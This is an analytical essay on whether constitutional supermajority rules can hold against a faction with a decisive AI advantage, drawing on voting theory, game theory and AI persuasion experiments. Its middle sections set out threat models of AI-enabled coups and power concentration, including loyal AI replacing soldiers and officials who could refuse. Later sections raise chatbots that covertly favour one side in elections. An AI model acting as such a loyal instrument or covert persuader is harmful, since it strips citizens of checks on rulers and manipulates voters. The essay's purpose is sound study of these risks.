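# Can supermajority rules for constitutional change withstand a faction with a decisive AI advantage?

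## What is a supermajority rule, and what would a decisive AI advantage be?

Under a supermajority rule, a proposal passes only if it wins a set share of the votes above one half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. In most countries, a bare majority of legislators can change an ordinary statute, but changing the constitution requires a larger vote, the agreement of several bodies, or both. Lawyers call this entrenchment, and it is meant to keep a party that wins one election from rewriting the rules for the next one.

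How well a supermajority rule works depends on how hard the extra votes are to get. A group far ahead of everyone else in artificial intelligence (AI) might win them much more easily than the people who wrote these rules had reason to expect. Here, "faction" means any such group, whether a party, a government, a company or an alliance of these.

### Four amendment rules

In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, which three-quarters of the states must then ratify. Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* puts these thresholds at 290 of 435 representatives, 67 of 100 senators and 38 of 50 states. In Germany, the parliaments of more than two-thirds of the states ratified the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). Amending it now takes two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in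 the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. Some of its provisions, such as the protection of human dignity, are unamendable, meaning no majority may lawfully change them.

Hungary has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without anyone else's approval. Finland also has a single chamber, but a simple majority must first approve the change, and the parliament elected next must then pass it by two-thirds. Parliament can act without waiting for the election if it declares the matter urgent by five-sixths of the votes.

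| Country | Vote in the main chamber | Further consent | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 290 of 435 | 67 of 100 senators, then 38 of 50 states | 146 representatives, 34 senators or 13 states |
| Germany | 420 of 630 | 46 of 69 Bundesrat votes | 211 members or 24 Bundesrat votes |
| Hungary | 133 of 199 | None | 67 members |
| Finland | 134 of 200, after an election | None, though voters choose the parliament that decides | 67 members |

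The last column shows the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops an amendment. All these figures assume full attendance, which matters under some rules. Germany and Hungary require two-thirds of all members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. Finland requires two-thirds of votes cast, so a faction that can keep its opponents away needs fewer votes. In a chamber of 100, two-thirds normally means 67 votes, but if thirty members stay away it means 47, which is less than half the chamber.

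### Why ask for more than a majority?

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Schwartzberg recounts that supermajority rules were first used to replace unanimity requirements, which let a single dissenter block a decision, rather than to restrain majorities. The American founders used them in the same way. The Articles of Confederation had required every state to agree to any change, while the new Constitution needed approval from only nine of the thirteen. The modern defence of supermajority rules, that high thresholds cure the faults of majority rule, took hold over the past two centuries.

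Part of that defence is that high thresholds slow change, which matters because people sign contracts and build institutions expecting the basic rules to hold. Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment also makes the changes that do pass smaller.

A toy legislature shows how this can happen. Ninety-nine members stand at points 1 to 99 on a line, the present law is at 20, and each member votes for whichever is nearer, the present law or the proposal. Counting down from 99, someone who wants to move the law upwards needs 50 votes for a majority. The last of these is from the member at 50, who will accept any increase to below 80. A two-thirds majority takes 66 votes, including that of the member at 34, who will accept only increases to below 48. A three-quarters majority also needs the member at 25, which lowers the limit to 30.

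This holds only while the members keep their positions. If a faction persuades the sixteen members between 34 and 49 to move to 50, any proposal that could have won a bare majority before can now win two-thirds.

High thresholds also give minorities bargaining power. If a third of the chamber can block an amendment, the other two-thirds have to find out what that third would accept. The American law professors McGinnis and Rappaport build a larger argument on this in *Originalism and the Good Constitution*. Legislators cannot easily undo what they entrench and may find themselves in the minority later, so they have reason to write rules that are fair to whoever loses. Bloom and Tebbe (2015), in *Countersupermajoritarianism*, describe this argument as a loose version of John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their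 own place in it. The argument is good for parties that expect to take turns in office, but much weaker for a faction that expects its lead to last, because that faction has a fair idea of its future position.

The most ambitious claim for supermajority rules is that wide agreement is evidence of quality. McGinnis and Rappaport argue that a constitution made under strict supermajority rules is likely to be a good one, drawing on a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options. The majority among 101 such voters will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A wider margin is stronger evidence. If the two options start out equally likely to be the better one and 100 such voters split 51 to 49, the odds that the larger side is right are only 2.25 to 1. If they split 67 to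 33, the odds are nearly a million to one.

The theorem gives almost no reason to trust a large majority if voters don't judge independently. If all 100 voters get their opinion from one adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 100 to nil puts the odds that they are right at 1.5 to 1, the same as the adviser's word alone. Bloom and Tebbe have a different worry, that the theorem may not apply well outside the jury room because political choices often involve more than two options and no plainly correct one. That seems right. But even if their worry is set aside, the theorem still needs voters who think for themselves, and a sufficiently powerful persuader could leave very few separate judgements behind a country's many votes.

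In The Calculus of Consent (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the best voting threshold minimises the sum of two things: the harm citizens can expect from decisions others impose on them, and the effort of reaching agreement. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of harmful decisions, which disappears under unanimity. But it also increases the time and bargaining needed, steeply so near unanimity, where every holdout can demand concessions. As Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* notes, Buchanan and Tullock also recognised that requiring approval by two chambers works like a supermajority rule, even if each chamber decides by simple majority.

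If AI made bargaining easier for everybody, their reasoning would favour higher thresholds, because agreement would be easier to reach. But if AI helped only one faction bargain, that faction could build its coalition more easily, and everyone outside the coalition would face a greater risk at any given threshold.

### The bias towards what already exists

A common objection to high thresholds is that they favour the status quo whether or not it deserves protection. Schwartzberg's first example is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the American constitution. Congress approved it in 1972 by well over two-thirds, and thirty-five states ratified it, but it failed in 1982, three states short. Seven votes in the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida decided the outcome. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters backed a new electoral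 system designed by an assembly of near-randomly chosen citizens, but the old system stayed because the government had required 60 per cent.

A theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May formalizes the complaint. It shows that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions together. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* identifies neutrality as one of the key conditions, meaning that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. A two-thirds rule is not neutral, because the old law stays in place whether the vote is 60 to 40 for change or 60 to 40 against it.

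The veto also doesn't necessarily go to people who need it. Schwartzberg (2014) argues in *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* that a minority with a constitutional veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. American senators, for example, used the filibuster, a delaying tactic that only a supermajority can end, against civil rights laws. *Not So Super Majorities* (2014), a post on the Canadian legal blog Double Aspect, contends that the argument from consensus also counts against supermajority rules, because the stricter the rule, the larger the majority that can come to think a provision is bad and still be unable to change it.

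Schwartzberg prefers majority votes slowed by delay and public deliberation to supermajority rules. The law professor Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, replies that this reintroduces the bias toward the status quo, since she too accepts that people need some stability to plan their lives. He has a point, but it doesn't settle whether slowed majority votes or supermajority rules are harder to misuse. If a faction has far better AI, the bias helps its opponents while they defend a sound constitution, but protects the faction once it has written in its own rules.

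### The assumption behind the threshold

The case for high thresholds assumes that nobody can assemble so large a coalition without winning broad and varied consent. Defenders of high thresholds seldom have to state this assumption, but McGinnis comes close in *A pragmatic defense of originalism*, arguing that supermajority rules let through only norms with substantial consensus and make it less likely that one party can entrench its programme alone. Schwartzberg warns about fictitious consensus behind the status quo but says less about manufactured consensus for change.

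"Less likely" is a claim about how politics usually goes, and the voting procedure does not test whether it holds. When American states ratify an amendment, the federal office that receives their papers checks that the documents are in order and carry an authenticating signature, according to the National Archives. It does not check how the votes came about. The founding consensus was also thinner in places than nine states out of thirteen suggests. Each state decided by simple majority, as Bloom and Tebbe point out, and New York ratified by 30 votes to 27.

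### What would make an AI advantage decisive?

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI so large that a faction's rivals, even combined, cannot match what it does with that lead in politics, the economy or the use of force. A party with somewhat better campaign software than its main opponent does not have such an advantage, and neither does a company with the top-ranked model if everyone else can get nearly the same results from the second-best one.

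The AI lead is the time rivals would need to reach the faction's current capability. A six-month lead may matter far more when progress is fast than when it is slow. The lead also has to last as long as the faction needs it, which depends partly on the amendment procedure. Hungary's parliament can amend the constitution without waiting for an election, whereas a Finnish government without a five-sixths majority must first get through one.

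Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes one way a small group could gain such an advantage. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of the others, and a few executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves. The study is about coups, but many of the AI capabilities it lists, such as propaganda, political strategy and searching for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards, would be just as useful to a faction that keeps to the amendment rules.

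Such a faction could use its AI in four ways, each subject to different limits. Persuasion changes what voters and legislators think. Electoral organisation affects which candidates stand where, which supporters turn out and how votes become seats, and it can work without changing anyone's opinion. Economic leverage works on people who remain unconvinced, through campaign money, threats to move jobs elsewhere, or side payments (money, office or another benefit given to a legislator in return for a vote). A law against bribery may hamper this third method but leave persuasion untouched. Coalition coordination means finding out what each possible ally wants, putting together a package that enough of them will accept, and holding them to it, all before the opposition can organise.

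In April 2025, Forethought judged that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to noticeably increase the risk of a coup. AI has progressed quickly since, and the systems of October 2026 can write software, argue a case and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But several rival companies offer systems of broadly similar strength, so a party that uses one can expect its opponents to use another. Nobody has shown that any party, government or company controls AI that its rivals together could not match, although it is hard for outsiders to judge what AI companies have but haven't released.

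### Three ways to fail

A supermajority threshold can fail because a faction meets it without broad consent. The votes are valid and correctly counted, but they come from one source of persuasion, from money, or from an electoral system that turned a modest lead into an enormous one. Meeting the threshold is then no longer evidence of the broad consent that McGinnis and Rappaport infer from it.

A supermajority rule can also fail because the faction uses it to protect its own advantages. In a chamber like Hungary's, a faction that gathers 133 votes once can write its advantages into the constitution. The opposition then needs 133 votes to remove them, so the faction can keep them with only 67 members.

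The faction could also ignore the rule, leaving the constitution's text unchanged and governing as it pleases. Its success would then depend on whether the people whose work it needs cooperate.

Reformers who want to protect a constitution often propose a higher threshold, and this would affect the three failures very differently. In a chamber of 199, going from two-thirds to three-quarters would raise the number of votes the faction needs to change the constitution from 133 to 150, but the number it needs to defend its gains would fall from 67 to 50. The higher threshold would do nothing against a faction that has stopped seeking votes.

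## Why would a powerful actor obey the rule at all?

James Madison, who did much to design the American constitution, feared that written limits on power would be "parchment barriers". In 1788 he wrote to Thomas Jefferson that real power in America lay with the majority of the community, and that a public determined to override written rights would do so. He expected the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court, if a rebellion alarmed people enough, even if the constitution prohibited it.

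Suppose a president needs 67 votes out of 100 to abolish the limit on terms in office, and gets 60. The president still commands the army, runs the treasury and has the support of most of the chamber. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why anyone in that position would obey a written limit such as a supermajority rule. Lawyers tend to answer that a court would stop the president. Levinson points out that this still leaves the question of why, in a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

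Madison's solution was to give power to people whose interests would lead them to defend the constitution. But as Levinson notes, Madison never explained what would keep those interests in line with the constitution, or why rules about who holds power should be harder to break than the rights they protect. Amendment procedures are rules about who holds power, so the doubt applies to them.

### A ruler and two groups of citizens

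Weingast (1997) uses game theory in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* to argue that officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens can coordinate to police those limits.

In a simple version of the game, a ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can keep to the constitution or violate it by taking something from A. Each group then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to resist. The violation succeeds unless both resist, in which case the ruler loses office and ends up with nothing. With payoffs invented for illustration, the ruler and each group start with 10, the ruler tries to take 4 from A, and a group that resists loses 1.

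| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler keeps to the constitution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The ruler violates it and nobody resists | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Only A resists | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Both resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the game is played once, B has no selfish reason to help A. When A resists, B gets 9 by joining in and 10 by staying out. A can predict this, so it accepts 6 rather than start a hopeless fight. The ruler can predict it too and goes ahead with the violation, although the two groups could have stopped it by giving up a combined 2, half of what A lost.

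B can gain by helping A if the ruler, or the next one, may try again. Suppose that if B helps A, later rulers leave both groups alone. If B doesn't help, neither group ever helps the other again, and in every later round the ruler takes 4 from one of them at random. B would then lose an average of 2 a round. Giving up 1 now to prevent those losses is worthwhile if the chance of each further round is at least one in three.

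A ruler can try to split the groups by promising B a share of what A loses. B then has to judge whether it will be the next to lose. Bandeira (2024) models a similar difficulty, in which a leader can bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the constitution. The paper emphasises how constitutions can give people a reason to oppose the leader.

Even a violation that hurts both groups can succeed. If the ruler takes 4 from each, a group that does nothing is left with 6. A group that resists ends up with 9 if the other group also resists and 5 if it doesn't. Resisting therefore leaves a group better off on average only if the chance that the other will join in is above one in four, so it will resist only if it believes the chance is that high. Two groups that both detest the violation may do nothing because each expects the other to do nothing.

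### What the written number adds

A written threshold can help with this second difficulty, knowing what others will do. People may argue for months over whether a new law gives a president too much power, but they are much less likely to argue over whether 131 votes is fewer than the 133 that an amendment needs in Hungary. Game theorists call such an obvious marker a focal point, because people who can't consult each other can still expect everyone to notice it. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* likewise argues that clearer rules make it more likely that citizens and the branches of government will agree that a government has exceeded its limits. In the example, the marker only has to raise each group's estimate of the other's chance of resisting above 25 per cent.

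However, a faction can dispute whether a vote met the threshold. If 170 of Hungary's 199 members of parliament turned up and 120 voted for an amendment, the faction could claim that two-thirds of those present was enough. The claim would be wrong, because the rule requires two-thirds of all members, but people who would have united against an open breach might disagree about a technical one.

The rule has a more serious weakness when the faction does get to 133 votes. People who would have resisted the amendment at 131 now have less reason to expect each other to object, even if the last few votes came from bribery. The clear threshold that helps people organise resistance to an amendment that falls short also makes it harder to organise against one that passes. This gives a faction that can obtain the votes improperly a good reason to do so.

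### When does a constitution enforce itself?

A constitution is self-enforcing when everyone able to break it expects to lose by doing so. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within about sixteen years. It argues that the survivors depend on each side being able to punish the other for breaking the bargain.

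*Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* (Mittal and Weingast) sets out three conditions for powerful actors to obey a constitution. One, the limit condition, is that the constitution must lower the stakes of politics by protecting what matters most to the people able to overthrow it. People who fear that they will lose everything under the next government may support a coup to prevent it. The paper cites Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as cases where high stakes led to constitutional failure. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast 2013) judges that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

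The consensus condition is another form of the coordination game. Citizens must be able to agree that a violation has occurred and act together against it. A clear rule helps them do this by serving as a focal point, but they must also think the rule benefits them. Few would risk much to defend a precise threshold that protected a constitution they hated.

The condition of adaptive efficiency requires a constitution to let people deal with new circumstances without breaking it. The Articles of Confederation, America's first constitution, did not meet this condition. In 1781 Congress asked the states for power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports. Every state had to agree, and Rhode Island effectively killed the proposal by itself (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, 2010). Other attempts to strengthen the national government also failed.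 In 1787 the reformers gave up on amending the Articles, wrote a new constitution, and put it to elected conventions in the states under a ratification rule they had written themselves.

This precedent suggests that a higher threshold is not necessarily safer. Unanimity is the strictest possible rule, yet the Americans got round it because the new procedure also had broad support. Mittal and colleagues note that even bitter disputes over the constitution's meaning never extended to its legitimacy. A faction with a powerful means of persuasion might hope to win similar support for a new procedure of its own.

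Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, use the limit condition to defend rules that constrain majorities. A constitution that responds more readily to the majority raises the stakes of losing, which gives powerful minorities more reason to act outside it. Supermajority rules can therefore make a constitution last longer if they protect groups with the power to disrupt it.

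Schwartzberg complained that constitutional vetoes often go to minorities who are already powerful, but on this theory, protecting those minorities keeps the peace. The proviso matters because the theory gives no comparable reason to protect people who can't cause trouble. Their safety has to come from allies who can, or from other people's sense of justice.

Rulers may also want limits on themselves. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that leaders need supporters who trust their promises, and that a leader who could cheat supporters after victory will find it hard to recruit them beforehand. A constitution that lets supporters punish a broken promise can therefore help the leader it restrains.

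### If machines replace the people who could refuse

All these explanations assume that a ruler needs other people. Forethought argues that advanced AI could end that need. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. During the Watergate scandal in 1973, the two most senior officials in the American Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the public and Congress against Nixon.

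AI systems and robots that could do all this work might be loyal to one person or a small group. A general strike would lose most of its force if machines could take over the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the takeover. Myerson's reason for rulers to accept limits would no longer apply, since a ruler doesn't have to promise machines a share of the spoils.

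This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a government buying robot soldiers in a hurry because it fears a foreign rival. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. The robots could then help overthrow the constitution simply because nobody made sure they would refuse.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes here for himself, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that political and military power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and others to pay for them through taxes. If machines can do the work and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer have to bargain with society. Ball adds that people could lose power in this way while still voting for their representatives.

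So far, the coordination game has assumed that joint resistance always brings the ruler down. Suppose instead that it works only some of the time, because machines can do much of what the two groups refuse to do, and that the ruler loses nothing if a revolt fails. With the payoffs in the table, the ruler gains on average by violating the constitution once resistance has less than about a 29 per cent chance of success, even when certain that both groups will resist. Below 25 per cent, A does better to submit. The two groups are then no longer protected by the fact that everyone agrees 131 is less than 133 and knows that everyone else agrees.

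Automation probably wouldn't weaken both groups equally. Suppose A consists of soldiers, clerks and factory workers whom machines can replace, and B of the engineers and owners who keep the machines running. A's resistance now makes no difference, and B can stop a violation without help. B will still defend itself, because it gives up 1 to keep 4. But A can't help B in return, so B no longer has a selfish reason to defend A, and the constitution might go on protecting only B.

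A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines a tenth at a time is unlikely to cross a clear line, because each step looks like ordinary procurement. Weingast observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) that agreement on constitutional limits often follows a crisis, and one of his main examples is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. No crisis has yet produced an accepted limit on how much of an army or police force a government may automate.

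Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts and can do physical as well as mental work. No government could staff its army, police and civil service with such systems today, and it is uncertain when one could. The systems also might not obey every order. Forethought expects pressure on developers to build AI that follows the law, and AI that reliably refused illegal orders could restrain a ruler better than frightened conscripts do. Whether anyone could keep AI refusing such orders is part of the wider problem of limiting AI capability.

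### Would a state that lived on AI still need its citizens?

A government depends on soldiers who can refuse to fight and taxpayers who can refuse to pay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that citizens would lose their leverage as taxpayers if AI did most of the productive work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, would have little incentive to keep representing them. The argument draws on research into rentier states, countries such as the Gulf monarchies whose governments are funded by oil and can ignore public opinion.

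Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, think the comparison with rentier states fails. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, a rentier state's income comes from abroad, and only a small part of the population is needed to collect it. Income from a country's own production doesn't count, however large. The typical Gulf government also owns the oil, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay tax on it. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would still rely on them to pay tax on the proceeds. They could refuse to pay or threaten to shut the systems down, much as workers can go on strike.

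Much then depends on who the owners are. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possibilities: the government owns a single dominant AI, a handful of companies compete fiercely, many people own cheap models that are nearly as good as the best, or AI agents own themselves and sell their labour. They criticise *Gradual Disempowerment* for giving these differences little attention. They add that tax policy partly determines who owns what. People who stood to lose their wages would vote for redistribution, and could use some of the money to acquire their own AI. They would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to produce what they wanted.

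Goldstein and Salib, however, don't think that democracy depends on wide ownership of AI labour. If one private company owned all the AI labour in a country, its owners would be a tiny minority of voters. A leader who wanted to win elections could regulate the company, tax it heavily or seize it, and spend the proceeds on everyone else. The economy might grow more slowly, but most voters would be better off, so the arrangement would be stable. Norway gives their argument some support, since it has a large, partly nationalised oil industry and a government that still answers to its voters.

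Citizens might not lose the power to revolt. New technology may make destructive weapons cheaper, which would give rulers more to fear from ordinary people. AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who deployed them. Human work could also keep its value for longer than pessimists expect, for example if AI is so productive elsewhere that it is cheaper to leave some jobs to people.

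I would be wary of relying on any of these, but each deserves weight.

Cheap weapons would help people who want to destroy a good constitution as much as those defending it. Disobedient AI agents would restrain a ruler, but Forethought is concerned with obedient ones. A job can pay well without giving the worker any power over the government; well-paid violinists, for example, could not bring down a ruler by going on strike.

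### Who owns the AI, and who controls the force?

One weakness in Goldstein and Salib's comparison between owners and strikers is that a government can confiscate a data centre but not a worker's skill. Owners who threaten to switch off their AI have leverage only if the government can't run the systems without them. They might have that leverage if the machines were abroad, or if the government needed the company's engineers to keep improving the systems. A government that already had its own equally good AI would have much less to fear from the threat.

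Even where the owners' threat is credible, it protects the owners, not necessarily other citizens. If five companies pay most of a country's taxes, the government has to keep those companies content, and they may not care whether anyone else keeps the vote. The government's dependence on taxes protects citizens in general only if ownership is widely spread.

The argument that voters could seize a dominant company doesn't depend on wide ownership, but it does require that elections still decide who governs and that someone will carry out the seizure. A company with a lot of money but no army is in a weak position if the people in the police and courts obey the elected government. But if the police depend on AI that secretly obeys the company, a law ordering the seizure won't be enforced. The company might also have used its influence to write protection from such laws into the constitution,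 so that a bare majority would no longer be enough.

The table shows what citizens could still withhold from a government that wanted to ignore the constitution.

| Who owns the most productive AI | If soldiers and police are people | If they are machines loyal to the government |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Service, but not much revenue | Almost nothing |
| One or a few companies | Service; the companies can also withhold revenue | Very little; the companies keep some leverage if the government can't run their AI |
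| Most citizens | Service and revenue | Revenue, unless the government can seize the AI |

Norway and the Gulf monarchies are relevant only to the middle column. They show that governments with plenty of oil money can be democratic or not, and Norway had democratic institutions before it found oil. But all of them still need human soldiers and officials. No state in history has been able to do without taxpayers and enforcers at the same time, so neither side can cite a case that tests the combination.

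The pessimists' argument is therefore strongest where a government owns the best AI and has automated its means of force. Goldstein and Salib's argument is strongest where ownership is widespread, or where an elected government can still rely on people to enforce its laws against a company. In most of these cases, control of force matters more than the source of revenue, because whoever controls force can usually take the revenue too.

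In 2026, using force still depends on people. A faction that announced an amendment with 131 of 199 votes, two short of the required 133, would need thousands of officers, judges and officials to treat it as law, and the shortfall would give each of them a simple reason to refuse. Superior AI would help the faction more in getting the two missing votes than in defying the rule.

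## How many votes can superior AI persuasion and campaigning win?

Voters elect the legislators who vote on amendments, and in some countries they also vote on amendments directly in referendums. A faction that could persuade enough voters could amend the constitution without bribing anyone or breaking any rule. In experiments, AI already changes people's minds more than skilled human persuaders do. Persuasion is harder in elections, because voters can ignore the AI, forget what it told them or listen to the other side.

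### Talking politics with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue by text with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model arguing for a position the researchers had chosen, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such chat. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they started out opposed.

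The model was more persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to people's values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would shift opinion most, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one rated highest. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o.

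*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in the 2024 American presidential election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Science in Poland, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, found shifts of up to 10 points.

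A four-point shift on such a scale need not add four votes in every hundred, because someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 for Harris still votes for Trump. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote that day, Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the chatbot supporting her, and Trump's by 1.4 among those who had talked to the one supporting him. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Mark Carney added 5.0 points to his share. David Rand, a senior author, gave a larger figure in The Star's *Studies* (2025), saying that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched. His figure is close to the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots, which combines the effects of both.

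The largest shift came among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, Scientific American reports. A referendum on an amendment may be more like that vote than a choice between Harris and Trump. Few voters have a settled opinion on how a country should appoint its judges, for example, and the ballot paper may not carry party names to guide them.

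### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

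| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

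The AI also persuaded people to give money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion eventually wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it was still present after a month.

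### Why campaigns win fewer votes than experiments

Ordinary campaigning provides a low baseline for comparison with AI. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Advertising a few months beforehand did seem to work, but according to *Mother Jones*, the effect had worn off by election day. The zero estimate covers contests in which most voters already have a party, so it may understate the effect of campaigning in a referendum.

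AI persuasion could have an effect above zero and still win few votes, because most people don't want a long political conversation with a machine. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised such conversations on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot two or more messages.

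Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. But this assumes that the chatbot works as well on the public as it did in their survey, and that an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its survey effect outside the survey. The median expert they consulted thought an advertisement would keep 14 per cent. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

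Campaigns in 2026 have met the same reluctance to talk. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even winning an extra vote from one in ten of them would have added only about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, and the group's figures don't show whether the texts made any difference.

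The Democratic firm Vector Political had similar results on a larger scale. Before November's midterm elections, it told CBS News that more than 3 million texts had led to over 35,000 conversations (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). One of the firm's partners told NPR that a few people talk to its AI for hours, but a woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed" (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

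Voters may be more willing to talk to a chatbot they chose themselves. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) describes voters using AI for help with long ballots such as California's, which has 14 propositions. An AI company doesn't have to interrupt these voters or pay for their attention. If it quietly favoured one side, it could reach far more voters than any texting campaign has.

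### From conversations to votes

The total gain is the effect on people who have the conversation, multiplied by the share of voters who have it and the share of the effect that lasts until polling day. For example, if AI wins an extra 4 votes from every 100 people it talks to, it talks to 30 per cent of voters, and half the effect lasts, the gain is 4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.6 percentage points.

The table applies the same calculation to other cases, using invented figures.

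| Campaign | Votes gained per 100 people reached | Share of voters reached | Share of effect that lasts | Gain in total vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text messages | 10 | 1% | Half | 0.05 points |
| The example above | 4 | 30% | Half | 0.6 points |
| A popular chatbot that favours one side | 10 | 60% | Half | 3 points |
| A chatbot that everyone uses until polling day | 13 | 100% | All | 13 points |

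A gain of 0.6 points can decide an almost tied election, but a supermajority rule usually leaves a bigger gap to close. British Columbia's electoral reform fell 2.3 points short of the required supermajority in 2005. If a campaign had gained 4 votes for every 100 people it talked to, and half of that effect had lasted, it couldn't have closed the gap even by talking to every voter. If it had gained 10 votes per 100 people, with half the effect lasting, it would have had to talk to 46 per cent of voters.

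A proposal with 55 per cent support is nearly 12 points short of two-thirds. Only the last row of the table closes that gap, and it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that a 13-point change of opinion produces 13 more votes per 100 people, although the election experiments found smaller changes in how people said they would vote. The second is that nobody argues back.

### When only one side has the better AI

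Suppose both sides talk to the same 30 per cent of voters, and half of each effect lasts. If their AI systems are equally good, the gains roughly cancel. If the faction's AI wins 4 votes per 100 people it talks to and the opposition's wins 3, the faction gains 0.15 percentage points. If the opposition's AI is as good as before but can reach only 1 per cent of voters, the faction's gain rises to almost 0.6 points. In this example, shutting opponents out of the channel gains about four times as many votes as having the more persuasive AI.

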